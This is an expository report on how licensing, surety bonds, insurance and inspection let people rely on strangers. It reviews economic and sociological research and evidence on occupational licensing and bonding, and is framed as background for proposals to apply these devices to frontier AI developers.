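# Licensing, bonding and insurance as substitutes for personal trust, and proposals to apply them to AI developers

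## What lets strangers rely on each other without personal knowledge?

Licensing, bonding, insurance and inspection can make it reasonable to rely on a stranger. A person who hires a cousin, or a builder who did good work for them last year, relies on personal trust, which is based on knowledge of someone's character or past dealings. Patients, airline passengers and bank customers mostly lack that knowledge, so they depend on impersonal trust, which is reliance on a stranger because an institution screens them, monitors them or agrees to cover losses they cause. Lawmakers and researchers now ask whether such institutions could do the same for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (laws usually define them by computing power and by revenue or spending). Outsiders mostly cannot check these companies' claims about the safety of their models,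 and most of the people a failure might harm have no past dealings with them.

### One electrician, four devices

A householder who finds an electrician through an advertisement to rewire her kitchen cannot judge the work. Plaster will soon cover most of it, and she may learn of a loose connection only when it starts a fire years later. A detailed contract would help her little. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987) pointed out that someone who lacks the knowledge to do a job usually lacks the knowledge to specify it, and afterwards cannot tell whether the other side kept to the terms. People also rely on strangers for far too many jobs to write a contract for each. Shapiro's examples from a single day range from the plant that purifies the water for the morning coffee to the company that makes the sleeping pills.

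Suppose the electrician has a licence, which is a permission the law requires for doing the work. A licensing board has tested the electrician's knowledge, which the householder could not have done, and it can take the licence away after serious complaints, so the electrician has a livelihood to lose. But if bad wiring burns the kitchen, the board will not pay for the damage, and an exam passed twenty years ago is weak evidence of how carefully the electrician works now.

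A surety bond adds a financial guarantee. A third party (the surety) promises to pay a protected party (the obligee) if the bonded party (the principal) fails in a duty. Here the electrician is the principal and the householder is the obligee. If the electrician takes the deposit and never finishes the job, the surety pays the householder and may then recover the money from the electrician. The electrician therefore bears the loss to the extent that they can repay it. A surety that doubts the electrician could repay it can decline to write the bond, which provides a second check on the electrician.

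Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under liability insurance, an insurer pays the damages that the electrician owes to others, up to a limit. Without it, the householder may win in court and collect nothing. Many small tradespeople are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them too little. An insurer has the money, and because it expects to pay, it has a reason to check on the policyholder. Shapiro described insurers setting standards, inspecting operations, demanding records and tying the premium to the policyholder's past claims. But an insurer, unlike a surety, does not normally ask for its money back. This can lead to moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else bears the cost of one's mistakes. Shapiro found opinion divided on whether insurers' checks outweigh this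 loss of care.

Of these devices, only inspection involves checking the kitchen itself. An inspector tests the circuits before the plaster goes on and can order the electrician to redo them. This provides direct evidence about the work that matters to the householder, but only about what an inspector can see or measure in a short visit.

Shapiro calls all such arrangements the "guardians of trust" and notes that they imitate what people do for themselves when they deal with someone they know. A customer who knows several electricians picks the one with a good record, keeps an eye on the work and complains to mutual friends if it goes wrong. Boards and inspectors do the picking and watching for people who have no record to consult, while bonds and insurance spread or repay the remaining losses.

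### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

The householder has two problems. She cannot tell whether an electrician is competent before hiring one (hidden quality), and she cannot see whether a competent one is taking care (hidden conduct). A licensing examination mainly addresses the first problem. It would not catch a skilled electrician who cuts corners, so for that she needs an inspector or some arrangement that penalizes carelessness.

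When customers cannot judge quality before they buy, good sellers can be driven out of the market. George Akerlof described how this happens in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes its title from American slang for bad used cars. The same argument applies to tradespeople, as some invented figures show. Half of them do work worth $1,000 to a customer, and half do work worth $200. Customers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average, $600. The competent workers need $700 a job, so they leave the trade. Once customers find out who is left, the price falls to $200. Each job the competent workers no longer do would have cost $700 and been worth $1,000, so $300 of value is lost, and customers who would gladly have paid for good work cannot find it.

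Competent tradespeople would stay in this market if they made up five in every eight, because average work would then be worth the $700 they need. A licensing examination can therefore be quite crude and still keep them. If it turns away 20 of the 50 incompetent workers and none of the competent ones, 50 of the remaining 80 are competent, which is five in eight. But if training and fees for the licence add $50 to the cost of each job, competent workers need $750, and the examination has to turn away at least 28 incompetent workers or the competent ones will leave as before.

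In Akerlof's own, bleaker model, no car sells at any price. The cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of p/2, and a buyer values it at 1.5 × p/2, or three-quarters of p, so nobody buys. At prices above 2, every car is on offer, but the average quality is 1 and a buyer will pay only 1.5. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out of existence, as well as what cheats take from their customers.

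Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of bad sellers or bad risks to crowd out good ones when buyers or insurers cannot tell them apart. Insurers face it too, which matters for any plan to use them as checkers. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had so much trouble buying medical cover. As the premium rises, healthier applicants drop out and those who remain cost more to insure, which forces the premium up again. In a 1956 survey he cited, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 per cent of those over 65 did. The figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because much American health insurance came through employers and older people had often stopped working. Still, an insurer that sold cheap cover to any electrician without asking about past fires could expect its first applicants to be those who had caused some.

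Besides licensing, Akerlof's list of remedies included guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller, and brand names and chains, which let a disappointed buyer retaliate by avoiding the whole brand. The economist Daniel Klein, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, used remedies like these to argue against compulsory licensing. Klein (1997), *How Markets Produce Trust*, opens with a motorist who loses a muffler in the middle of Iowa and has to choose between Joe's Auto Repair and a branch of the Meineke chain. The motorist will never return to either, but Meineke's parent company wants the motorist's business elsewhere, and it sends "mystery shoppers" with broken cars to check on its own branches. Manufacturers of electrical goods likewise pay a private firm, Underwriters' Laboratories, to test their products and put its mark on the ones that pass. Klein argued that if voluntary arrangements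 would have delivered the quality anyway, licensing has costs and no benefits.

A brand disciplines its branches only if customers discover bad work fairly soon and can connect it with the firm that did it, as they can with mufflers. A bad electrical joint behind plaster may go unnoticed for years, and if it starts a fire, the fire may spread to a neighbour who never chose the electrician and so has no business to take elsewhere.

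### From known people to institutions

People traded long before licensing boards existed, and they still use older ways of establishing trust. *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005) summarises three sources of trust that the sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished in a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920. The first is past dealings, known first-hand or by reputation. The second is shared background, since people of the same family, ethnicity or sex assume that they understand each other's expectations. The third is institutions, such as professional membership, banks and legal regulation, and it is the only one that works between people who share neither a history nor a background.

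Zucker argued that Americans came to need the third source because changes in the country were undermining trust based on past dealings. According to Shapiro's account of the study, immigration and internal migration had mixed the population, trade increasingly crossed group boundaries and long distances, and firms grew, failed and replaced one another too quickly for anyone to build a record with them. Brand names spread in the same period. Klein described late nineteenth-century companies such as National Biscuit and Standard Oil putting one name on many products, so that buyers in the new national market could judge an unfamiliar product by a familiar one.

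According to Möllering, Zucker saw institutions as shared rules that let both sides know what to expect, and not chiefly as guarantors that pay up or punish. A licence partly works this way too. The householder and the electrician both know roughly what a licensed electrician does and does not do, and most jobs go smoothly because of this, without anyone thinking about the licensing board.

Where institutions are weak, lenders who know their borrowers personally can charge much more. In Akerlof's example from rural India, village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent while the big city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10 per cent. The moneylenders knew which neighbours would repay. An outsider who borrowed in the city and undercut them in the village would lose money, because he would attract the borrowers they had turned down.

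Mark Granovetter, another sociologist, thought that trust still depends mostly on personal ties, even in rich industrial economies. *Economic Action and Social Structure* (Granovetter, 1985) argues that contracts and authority structures substitute for trust rather than produce it, and that people with nothing else to rely on would look for clever ways around them. Given the choice, people deal with those they already know, because past dealings provide detailed information with little effort and the other party usually wants the next job. Business relationships also become partly social over time, so cheating would mean betraying a friend. In line with this view, many householders ask their neighbours for a recommendation before they look up anyone's licence number.

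Granovetter recognised that personal ties can also enable fraud. An embezzler first needs the confidence of colleagues, and large frauds need accomplices who trust one another. Some evidence comes from Shapiro's random sample of files from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, covering 1948 to 1972. Granovetter reported in a later book chapter, posted online as *CH3 Trust in the Economy* (2018), that cases in which at least some of the victims knew the offender outnumbered those in which they were strangers. People may simply do more of their investing through acquaintances, so this doesn't show that acquaintances are more dangerous than strangers, but it does show that knowing someone is a poor defence against a determined swindler.

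Shapiro accepted that people prefer to deal with parties they know when they have the choice. She replied to Granovetter that they often have no such choice in the dealings where they most need someone to act for them, because those dealings are meant to bridge distance or pool the money of thousands of people. A saver may like the clerk at the bank and still know nothing about where the deposits go.

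They disagree less than they seem to. A surety that has bonded the same electrician for ten years has much the kind of knowledge that Granovetter valued, and a householder relies on that knowledge when she asks for a bonded electrician. Klein made the same point about shops. The customer deals regularly with the retailer, and the retailer with the manufacturer, so the customer and the manufacturer can rely on each other without ever meeting. On this view, institutions work best when someone in the chain is a specialist with long experience of the party in question. A surety or insurer facing a new trade has few past jobs and hardly any claims to learn from, so it has much less knowledge for others to rely on.

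### Who guards the guardians?

The householder does not know the examiner, the surety, the insurer or the inspector either. Shapiro's central argument is that she has to trust them for the same reasons, and with the same risks, as she trusted the electrician. They know more than she does, work out of her sight, and have discretion they can abuse. Some inspectors take bribes. Professional bodies may go after marginal practitioners and overlook bad habits common among their respectable members. An auditor who reports bad news about a client may lose the client, and Shapiro noted that a single client can supply half or more of an accounting firm's revenue.

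Insurance and bonds are promises about the future, so they can fail when someone needs them. In the early days of surety bonding, courts commonly asked sureties for statements showing that they could pay, but nobody kept the statements up to date, and a surety that was solvent at the start might be insolvent when the default came years later. Swindlers have also exploited people's trust in guarantees. Some told investors that an insurer backed the scheme, when the insurer was a shell company with no assets, run by the swindlers or their associates. Others sought inspection or certification because passing attracts customers, and hoped for an incompetent or corrupt inspector.

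When a guardian fails, the usual response is to add another to oversee it, such as a regulator for insurers or an overseer for auditors. But the new guardian is also a stranger, so people need some reason to trust it too. Shapiro called the result an "inflationary spiral". Extra rules also interfere with the service, because customers hire experts for their judgement and each rule leaves less room for it.

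Not everyone accepts that the spiral has no end. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that people need not understand or trust a whole system; they need only trust that its controls work and see that everyone else does too. Möllering agreed with him on this point, arguing that the spiral starts only if people answer every doubt with a further control and never accept that the system apparently works. This describes well how most people come to switch on the kitchen lights without worrying, but it leaves open whether they are right to, since depositors in a bank that is about to fail may feel just as comfortable.

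Shapiro admitted to drawing with "very broad strokes", and she ended by asking why people so rarely take the many chances to cheat that she had described. She identified where abuse can enter but did not estimate how often it does. How much the regress matters in a given trade probably depends on whether each guardian is easier to check than the thing it guards. An insurance regulator can count an insurer's reserves without knowing anything about wiring, so the extra level of checking helps. The gain from checking an inspector is less certain, because someone may have to go back to the kitchen and retest the circuits to find out whether the inspector tested them.

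## Does occupational licensing raise quality, or only prices?

About one in five employed American adults holds an occupational licence, according to *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). Nearly every state licenses barbers, practical nurses and truck drivers, as well as doctors and lawyers. States differ on many other jobs. Dispensing opticians, who fit and sell glasses, need a licence in 21 states but not in the other 29. Economists have used these differences, and the dates when states passed their laws, to estimate how licensing affects customers.

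### From application to removal

Applicants for a licence usually complete a training programme and then pass an examination. The burden varies widely. Tractor-trailer drivers need a medical check, a knowledge test and a road test, while trainee electricians spend several years in classes and an apprenticeship. Most states require cosmetologists to complete at least 1,500 hours of instruction or apprenticeship. Boards often also check an applicant's character, and some licensing laws exclude people with felony convictions.

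The licence gives its holder a scope of practice, the tasks that the law reserves for licence holders. It also limits what the holder may do. An optician may supply glasses to a prescription but may not examine eyes or diagnose disease. Anyone who does reserved work without a licence risks a fine or prosecution, and some boards have enforced this on a large scale. Illinois began licensing medical practitioners in 1877. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites the state board's estimate that within a year the law had driven out at least 1,400 practitioners who had no medical degree.

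After issuing a licence, the board mostly waits for complaints. When a customer, a colleague or a court reports a problem, the board investigates, and after a hearing it can reprimand the licensee, order more training, or suspend or revoke the licence. Revocation ends the licensee's career in that state, so in principle it is a more serious threat than most lawsuits.

Registration and voluntary certification are milder than licensing because both let untested people work. Registration puts practitioners' names on an official list without testing their skill. Under voluntary certification, a public or private body tests practitioners who ask and lets those who pass use a title. A householder who wants her kitchen rewired could then choose a certified electrician or pay less for one without a certificate. Licensing removes the cheaper option, so preferring it to certification requires a reason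 to take that choice away from her. For example, she might misjudge the danger, or her neighbours might bear part of it.

### What theory predicts

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland found that a minimum standard can, in a number of cases, repair the kind of market Akerlof had described, although it is not generally the ideal remedy.

Akerlof's used-car example, in which nothing sells, shows how this works if tradespeople replace the cars. Their quality again runs evenly from 0 to 2, and customers value their work at 1.5 times what they could earn elsewhere. If an examination excludes everyone whose quality is below 2/3, the average quality of those who pass is 4/3, so customers will pay 1.5 times that, or 2. This is just enough to keep even the best workers in the trade, so the market works again.

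If the examiners raised the pass mark from two-thirds to 1, average quality would rise to 1.5 and the price to 2.25. Workers who still passed would earn 0.25 more per job for the same work. Customers would be no better off, because the higher price would fully offset the higher average quality. Workers between two-thirds and 1, a sixth of the original field, would lose out, even though their work was worth more than it cost. Excluding them would eliminate about 16 per cent of the total gains from trade.

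Leland similarly warned, based on his own model, that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. According to a summary of the paper by the blog Healthcare Economist, he also thought that certification would probably serve everyone at least as well as a licence. Michael Metzger re-examined the model in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency. He agreed that markets tend to deteriorate when customers cannot judge quality, but found that a minimum standard may or may not help, so showing that a market has this problem is not enough to justify a licence.

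Leland dealt with hidden quality. The economist Carl Shapiro (1986) argued in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* that compulsory training can also help with hidden conduct, which an entrance examination seems unable to address. Training makes good work easier, so there is less temptation to do bad work. An electrician who has made a thousand sound joints, for example, saves little time by making a bad one. But customers who care little about quality lose, because they must pay for training they would rather do without. Shapiro found that licensing and certification both tend to favour customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who do not.

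Milton Friedman wanted to abolish compulsory occupational licences, even for doctors. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) he pointed out that the people who demand licensing for a trade are usually already in it, and are seldom its customers. A limit on the number of barbers matters a great deal to every barber but little to any one customer, who pays only a few extra dollars for a haircut, so barbers organise and end up supplying the members of the licensing board. When an industry uses regulation for its own benefit in this way, economists call it capture. New licensing laws often exempt existing practitioners, a practice known as grandfathering. This fits Friedman's account well, because the people lobbying for the standard get the higher prices without having to do the training.

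Both sides expect licensing to raise prices. They disagree about whether it also raises quality, so data on practitioners' earnings alone cannot show which side is right.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best evidence that licensing can make people safer comes from American childbirth in the early twentieth century. Most women gave birth at home with one attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so a death could reasonably be thought to result from that person's care. Midwifery was unregulated before the licensing laws, so Anderson and colleagues could study the move from no rules to some. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began licensing midwives, in different years. The researchers compared each state's maternal deaths before and after its law with the trend in other states, allowing for factors such as women's suffrage, the number of doctors, and the quality of water and milk.

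Midwife licensing laws cut maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. These deaths averaged about 648 per 100,000 live births over the period, and the laws prevented roughly 43 per 100,000, or one for every 2,300 births. If midwives attended 40 per cent of births, as they did before the First World War, and the laws affected only their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 per cent.

Some states might have passed midwife laws while also teaching the public about hygiene, so a fall in maternal deaths caused by the teaching could be wrongly attributed to the laws. Anderson and colleagues therefore checked deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Neither changed when states introduced the laws. Maternal deaths also were not already falling faster in the states that were about to pass a law.

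Some of the requirements were light. Mississippi required no examination or diploma, and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California required graduation from a recognised school and an examination by the state medical board. Even the least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5 per cent. The estimated reduction was larger in states that required midwifery school, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect was also stronger in cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws much more strictly than in the countryside.

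As Friedman would have expected, doctors led the campaign against midwives, and many of them wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of maternal deaths, although studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Yet the resulting laws saved lives, so a self-interested motive does not prove that a licence is useless. The number of trained midwives did not fall noticeably, but nobody counted the neighbours and grandmothers who also delivered babies, and the study has no data on what midwives charged.

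Midwife licensing has had a different effect in recent decades. Jessica Kiser used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, and she found little effect on the health of mothers or infants. Licensing widened the choice of attendant, mainly for college-educated women with low-risk pregnancies, at a time when childbirth was already far safer.

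### Stricter rules for dentists

Every American state licenses dentists, so researchers can only compare stricter licensing with looser licensing. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, did this using the dental exams given to new Air Force recruits, who had grown up under different states' rules.

*Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working-paper version, explains how the two economists graded the states. In a heavily regulated state, fewer than 80 per cent of candidates passed the dental examination, and the board did not readily accept dentists licensed elsewhere. In a lightly regulated state, more than 90 per cent passed, and the board had some arrangement for accepting outsiders. Recruits from the strict states had no better teeth, but moving from the loosest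 regime to the strictest raised the price of dental services by 14 to 16 per cent, and dentists in the strict states earned 10 per cent more. The likely mechanism appears in an earlier paper, Kleiner and Kudrle's *Do Tougher Licensing Provisions Limit Occupational Entry?* (1992), which found that higher failure rates deterred people from entering dentistry.

Diet and fluoride also affect teeth, and 18-year-olds have had little time to suffer from poor fillings, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But other research on small changes to existing rules gives similar results. Anderson and colleagues reviewed several examples. Requiring doctors to supervise certified nurse-midwives had no detectable effect on birth weight or birth injuries. Stopping nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs did not change infant mortality, but it made routine check-ups for children more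 expensive. Rules for child-care centres reduced the number of centres but improved the care they provided.

### Occupations that only some states license

Kleiner and Soltas studied licensing across the whole US labour market. They used the government's main household survey, which since 2015 has asked workers whether they hold a licence. For each occupation in each state, they calculated the share who said yes, then compared it with the shares for the same occupation in other states and for other occupations in the same state. Moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised hourly wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, and cut the number of people doing the job by 29 per cent.

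Kleiner and Soltas used spending to judge whether customers gained. If a licence makes the work better, customers should be willing to pay more for it and will not cut back much as the price rises, but if it only keeps people out of the occupation, they will buy much less. The estimates imply that total spending on newly licensed work fell by about a tenth, although the figure is imprecise. Kleiner and Soltas concluded that customers valued the licensed work more highly, by enough to offset about 80 per cent of the price increase. Licensing therefore did more than raise prices in these occupations, but the improvement was worth slightly less to customers than the extra they paid.

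The licence delayed workers' start in the job by more than a year, and higher wages made up for only about 60 per cent of what the training cost them. Overall, licensing reduced the value that the occupation created by about 12 per cent, with workers bearing 70 per cent of the loss and customers 30 per cent.

These figures are uncertain. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, they found a smaller fall in employment, about 8 per cent, which could be due to chance. Their estimate of a 12 per cent loss depends on two numbers taken from other research, and plausible alternatives to those numbers give losses of 8 to 22 per cent. The loss to customers, taken alone, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

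The method also omits harm to anyone except the customer. A fire that spreads from the kitchen to the house next door does not affect what the householder is willing to pay an electrician. Kleiner and Soltas calculated that benefits to third parties would have to be about as large as the benefits to customers to reverse the result. They thought this implausible for the occupations in their study but acknowledged there was hardly any evidence either way.

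### Licences and online reviews

Customers now have online reviews, which Leland's customers did not. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied transactions on a large American platform where people hire professionals for home improvements. The platform shows customers' reviews and whether it has verified a professional's licence. Reviews affected customers' hiring choices more than licences did, and a separate survey of consumers outside the platform gave a similar result. There was some evidence that customers treat a licence and good reviews as substitutes. In states with stricter licensing requirements, professionals faced less competition and prices were higher, but demand and customer satisfaction were no higher.

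In a second study of home services, *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* (2022), Blair and Fisher examined the supply of workers. They used 21 million observations from a marketplace that turns customers' searches into sales leads, which tradespeople can accept or ignore. Using two natural experiments, they found that tradespeople accepted fewer of the leads when a task required a licence.

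This evidence from customer reviews counts fairly strongly against strict licensing for painting or tiling, but much less so for wiring. Customers review an electrician once the lights come on, and may give five stars to one who arrived on time but left the wiring dangerous. Reviews are a good measure of what customers can see, but people mostly want licensing for what they can't. Finding out whether strict licensing prevents fires would require comparing fire rates under stricter and looser rules.

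### What a licence tells employers

Employers also use a licence as information about its holder. Blair and Chung (2017), in *Occupational Licensing Reduces Racial and Gender Wage Gaps*, found that licensing narrowed the wage gap between Black and white men by 43 per cent, and the gap between women and white men by 36 to 40 per cent. Black men benefited especially from licences that the law denies to people with felony convictions. Some employers who don't know whether an applicant has a criminal record guess from his race, and such a licence shows that he has no felony conviction. For women, the gain did not depend on these bans and came partly from the training. Voluntary certificates raised white men's wages as much as licences did, but raised the wages of women and Black men by less.

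In the later version of the work, *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing*, Blair and Chung (2025) find that the benefit to Black men from licences that restrict felons was largest at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Employers who cannot ask have more use for a licence as evidence about an applicant's record.

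Blair and Chung formalized the idea in *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (2020). Employers learn nothing from a free licence, because everyone has one, or from an infinitely expensive one, because nobody does. The best cost lies somewhere in between, so some of the expense that Kleiner and Soltas counted against licensing is what makes a licence informative. But licensing that provides this information also shuts people with convictions out of the job, whether or not their offence was relevant to it. Higher wages for licensed workers are also not evidence that customers are safer.

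### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. In 1900 an American midwife might never have heard that she should wash her hands, and even Mississippi's cursory vetting corrected that. A dental board that lowers its pass rate from 90 to 80 per cent, by contrast, is turning away people who have already been through dental school. The first rules in a dangerous trade can remove gross ignorance, which leaves less for later rules to improve.

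The danger of the work matters too. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued a licence more in occupations that more states license. From that trend, they estimated that a licence adds nothing to what customers will pay in an occupation that no state licenses, and about 50 per cent in one that every state licenses, which would be enough to make licensing worthwhile there. Their main sample left out universally licensed occupations, so this is an extrapolation, and individual occupations vary a lot around the trend. But it suggests that states have been roughly right about which occupations to license, and that the 12 per cent loss should not be used to judge the licensing of surgeons.

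Who sits on the licensing board also matters. Doctors and health officials ran the boards that licensed midwives, and although they had their own reasons to restrict midwives, they had none to raise midwives' fees. Dentists, by contrast, commonly regulate their own trade. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board when it ordered cheaper competitors without dental licences to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is not exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

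Boards also differ in how much they use their power to punish, and critics say they use it too little. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing*, an entry in a free-market economics encyclopedia, calls the failure to discipline licensees perhaps the most frequent criticism of licensing. Professionals dislike reporting one another, and boards tend to pursue unlicensed competitors more vigorously than bad licensees. According to the entry, when a board does discipline a licensee, the reason is unlikely to be harm to a customer and more likely to be a breach of rules that limit competition. If that is right, many boards check competence once and then do little about conduct for the rest of a licensee's career. Midwife laws had a stronger effect in cities, where officials enforced them, which fits the view that licensing is much less effective without enforcement.

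### When a licence earns its cost

Licensing is most likely to be worth the higher prices when a mistake can kill or ruin someone and the customer cannot detect it in time, or when much of the harm falls on people who never chose the provider. When customers can judge the work within days and nobody else is at risk, certificates or reviews give them most of the same information and still let them hire cheaper workers.

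Even in a dangerous trade, licensing can raise quality only if the examiners know what prevents the harm. Examiners of midwives knew that clean hands and an early call to a doctor saved lives, and both practices were inexpensive to teach and easy to ask about in an examination. In a trade where experts still disagree about which practices are safe, as they do about frontier AI, an examination may cover only what is easy to test.

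A license should require only training that reduces harm. Practitioners profit when fewer people can enter their trade, so they are badly placed to judge how much training is enough. This argues for letting them advise the licensing board without holding a majority on it, and for applying new standards to existing licensees as well as newcomers. The board also has to find and remove bad licensees. It needs inspectors or accident records as well as complaints, because victims of hidden faults often do not know whom to complain about.

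## How does a surety bond work, and does it change behaviour?

A surety that backs a careless builder may have to pay for the builder's failure, so it has a stronger reason to check than a licensing board, which loses no money if it licenses the same builder. How much a bond achieves depends mainly on its size compared with the possible harm, and on whether the surety can tell careful firms from careless ones.

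### A contractor's bond, step by step

Suppose a federal agency wants a contractor to repair a courthouse for $5 million (the figures are invented). The contractor is the principal and the agency is the obligee. The contractor applies to a surety, which examines its accounts, bank credit, past jobs and current work, much as a bank would before making a loan. If satisfied, the surety promises the agency that it will make good a default by the contractor, up to a maximum called the penal sum, which here is the full $5 million. The contractor pays a premium of, say, 1 per cent, or $50,000, and agrees to repay anything the surety pays out. The surety often makes the owners of the business sign the repayment agreement too, which puts their own savings at risk.

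Halfway through the job, the contractor runs out of money and stops work. Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Government Contracts and Termination for Defaults* explains that on federal projects, the agency terminates the contract for default and then turns to the surety for a remedy. The surety may hire another builder to finish, find a replacement for the agency to hire, or simply pay. If the agency still holds $2 million of the contract price and finishing costs $2.8 million, the surety must cover the remaining $0.8 million. It then seeks repayment from the contractor and its owners. If it recovers only $0.5 million, it loses $0.3 million, as much as it earns in premiums on six bonds of this size.

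A surety therefore tries to back only firms that will finish the work or can repay the surety if they don't. A motor insurer expects a certain number of crashes each year and sets premiums to cover them, but a surety expects no net loss on a bond, and its premium is mostly a fee for the use of its credit. Some principals do default and fail to repay, but a surety would normally turn down an applicant it expected to do so. For a contractor that depends on public work, a refusal can be as serious as losing a licence.

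In the United States, the Miller Act makes such bonds compulsory for federal construction contracts of more than $100,000. *A Primer on Federal Miller Act Claims* (Panichelli, 2023) describes the two bonds that the main contractor must provide. A performance bond protects the government if the contractor fails to do the work, and a payment bond protects subcontractors and suppliers if the contractor fails to pay them. On a private job, an unpaid supplier can usually make a claim against the building, but suppliers can't do this with federal property. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals considered the bonding requirement so important that it treated the clause as part of contracts that had omitted it.

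The electrician's bond from the start of this report is a licence bond, which a state or city requires before issuing the licence. These bonds are often small, and one bond commonly covers all of a tradesperson's customers. If three customers each lose $20,000 and the bond is for $25,000, they have to share the $25,000.

Mining and drilling companies post bonds to guarantee that they will clean up their sites. A company that leases federal land for oil or gas must provide a bond before it disturbs the ground, according to *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages these leases. If the company doesn't plug its wells and restore the land, the bureau can collect on the bond. Cleanup is harder to guarantee than a courthouse repair, which takes a year or two, because a well may produce for decades and the company has to plug it just when the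 well has stopped earning money.

### Firms with too little to lose

Bonds can change how much care a firm takes, even if nobody ever claims on them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents caused by people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they do. Such a firm compares the cost of a precaution with what it could itself lose, and ignores the rest of the harm.

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets could cause $100 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 2 per cent a year, and a precaution costing $0.5 million a year would cut it to 1 per cent. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million a year, which is twice what it costs. But the firm can lose only its $10 million, so the precaution would save it just $0.1 million a year, and the firm declines to pay for it.

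Suppose the law requires a $100 million bond. After an accident, the surety pays $100 million and recovers the firm's $10 million, so the surety's net loss is $90 million. The surety's expected loss is $1.8 million a year without the precaution and $0.9 million with it. If the premium equals the surety's expected loss, the precaution cuts the firm's premium by $0.9 million a year and its own expected losses by $0.1 million, so the firm takes it.

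The table adds two cases in which the bond fails. The figures leave out the $0.5 million cost of the precaution, so the firm takes the precaution only if the saving is more than $0.5 million.

| Arrangement | Firm's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | $0.2m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| $30m bond, surety can observe the precaution | $0.6m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
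| $100m bond, surety can observe the precaution | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| $100m bond, surety cannot observe the precaution | $2.0m | $1.9m | $0.1m |

On these figures, the bond has to exceed $50 million, half of the possible harm, before the precaution saves the firm more than it costs. A $30 million bond gives victims more money but leaves the firm as careless as before. Even a full bond doesn't make the firm more careful if the surety can't observe the precaution, because the premium is then the same whether or not the firm takes it. The firm still has its own $10 million at stake, since the surety can recover that money from it. Under liability insurance with no such right of recovery, the firm would have nothing at stake and would save nothing by taking care.

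A bond also affects whether the firm operates. Without one, the firm bears $0.2 million of the $2 million of harm it is expected to cause each year, so it may stay in business even if its work is worth less than the harm. With a full bond, it pays $1.5 million a year for the precaution, the premium and its own expected losses. If it can't earn that much, society is better off when it closes.

Unlike in ordinary suretyship, the surety in this example knows from the start that the firm could never repay $90 million, so it is really selling insurance. Many sureties would refuse, or demand collateral that a $10 million firm doesn't have. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepted that requirements of this kind may keep out some parties that have few assets but whose activity is worthwhile.

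### The Texas bonding rule

Texas oil and gas producers provide the best test of these predictions. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a rule that required all of them to post bonds, after a 1991 rule had covered only some. A fifth of producers took in less than about $27,000 a year, while the largest took in $2.3 billion, according to the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Plugging a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so the smallest producers could often walk away from wells they couldn't afford to plug.

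The legislature passed the law in June 2001. From March 2002, each producer had to show a bond when it next renewed its annual operating licence. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, assigns the renewal months, and producers can't change them. Over the following year, some producers already had bonds while otherwise similar ones didn't yet need them, so Boomhower could compare the two groups' output in the same month.

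The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from small firms. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 per cent left in the year of the rule, up from 17 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7 per cent left in each year.

Production fell much less than the number of firms. Among the smaller four-fifths of producers, output dropped by about 5 per cent once the bond came due. Many firms sold their good wells instead of shutting them. The smallest three-fifths of producers transferred 13 per cent of their high-quality leases that year, compared with 4 per cent in the surrounding years. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that stopped was mainly high-cost and may have done more harm than good.

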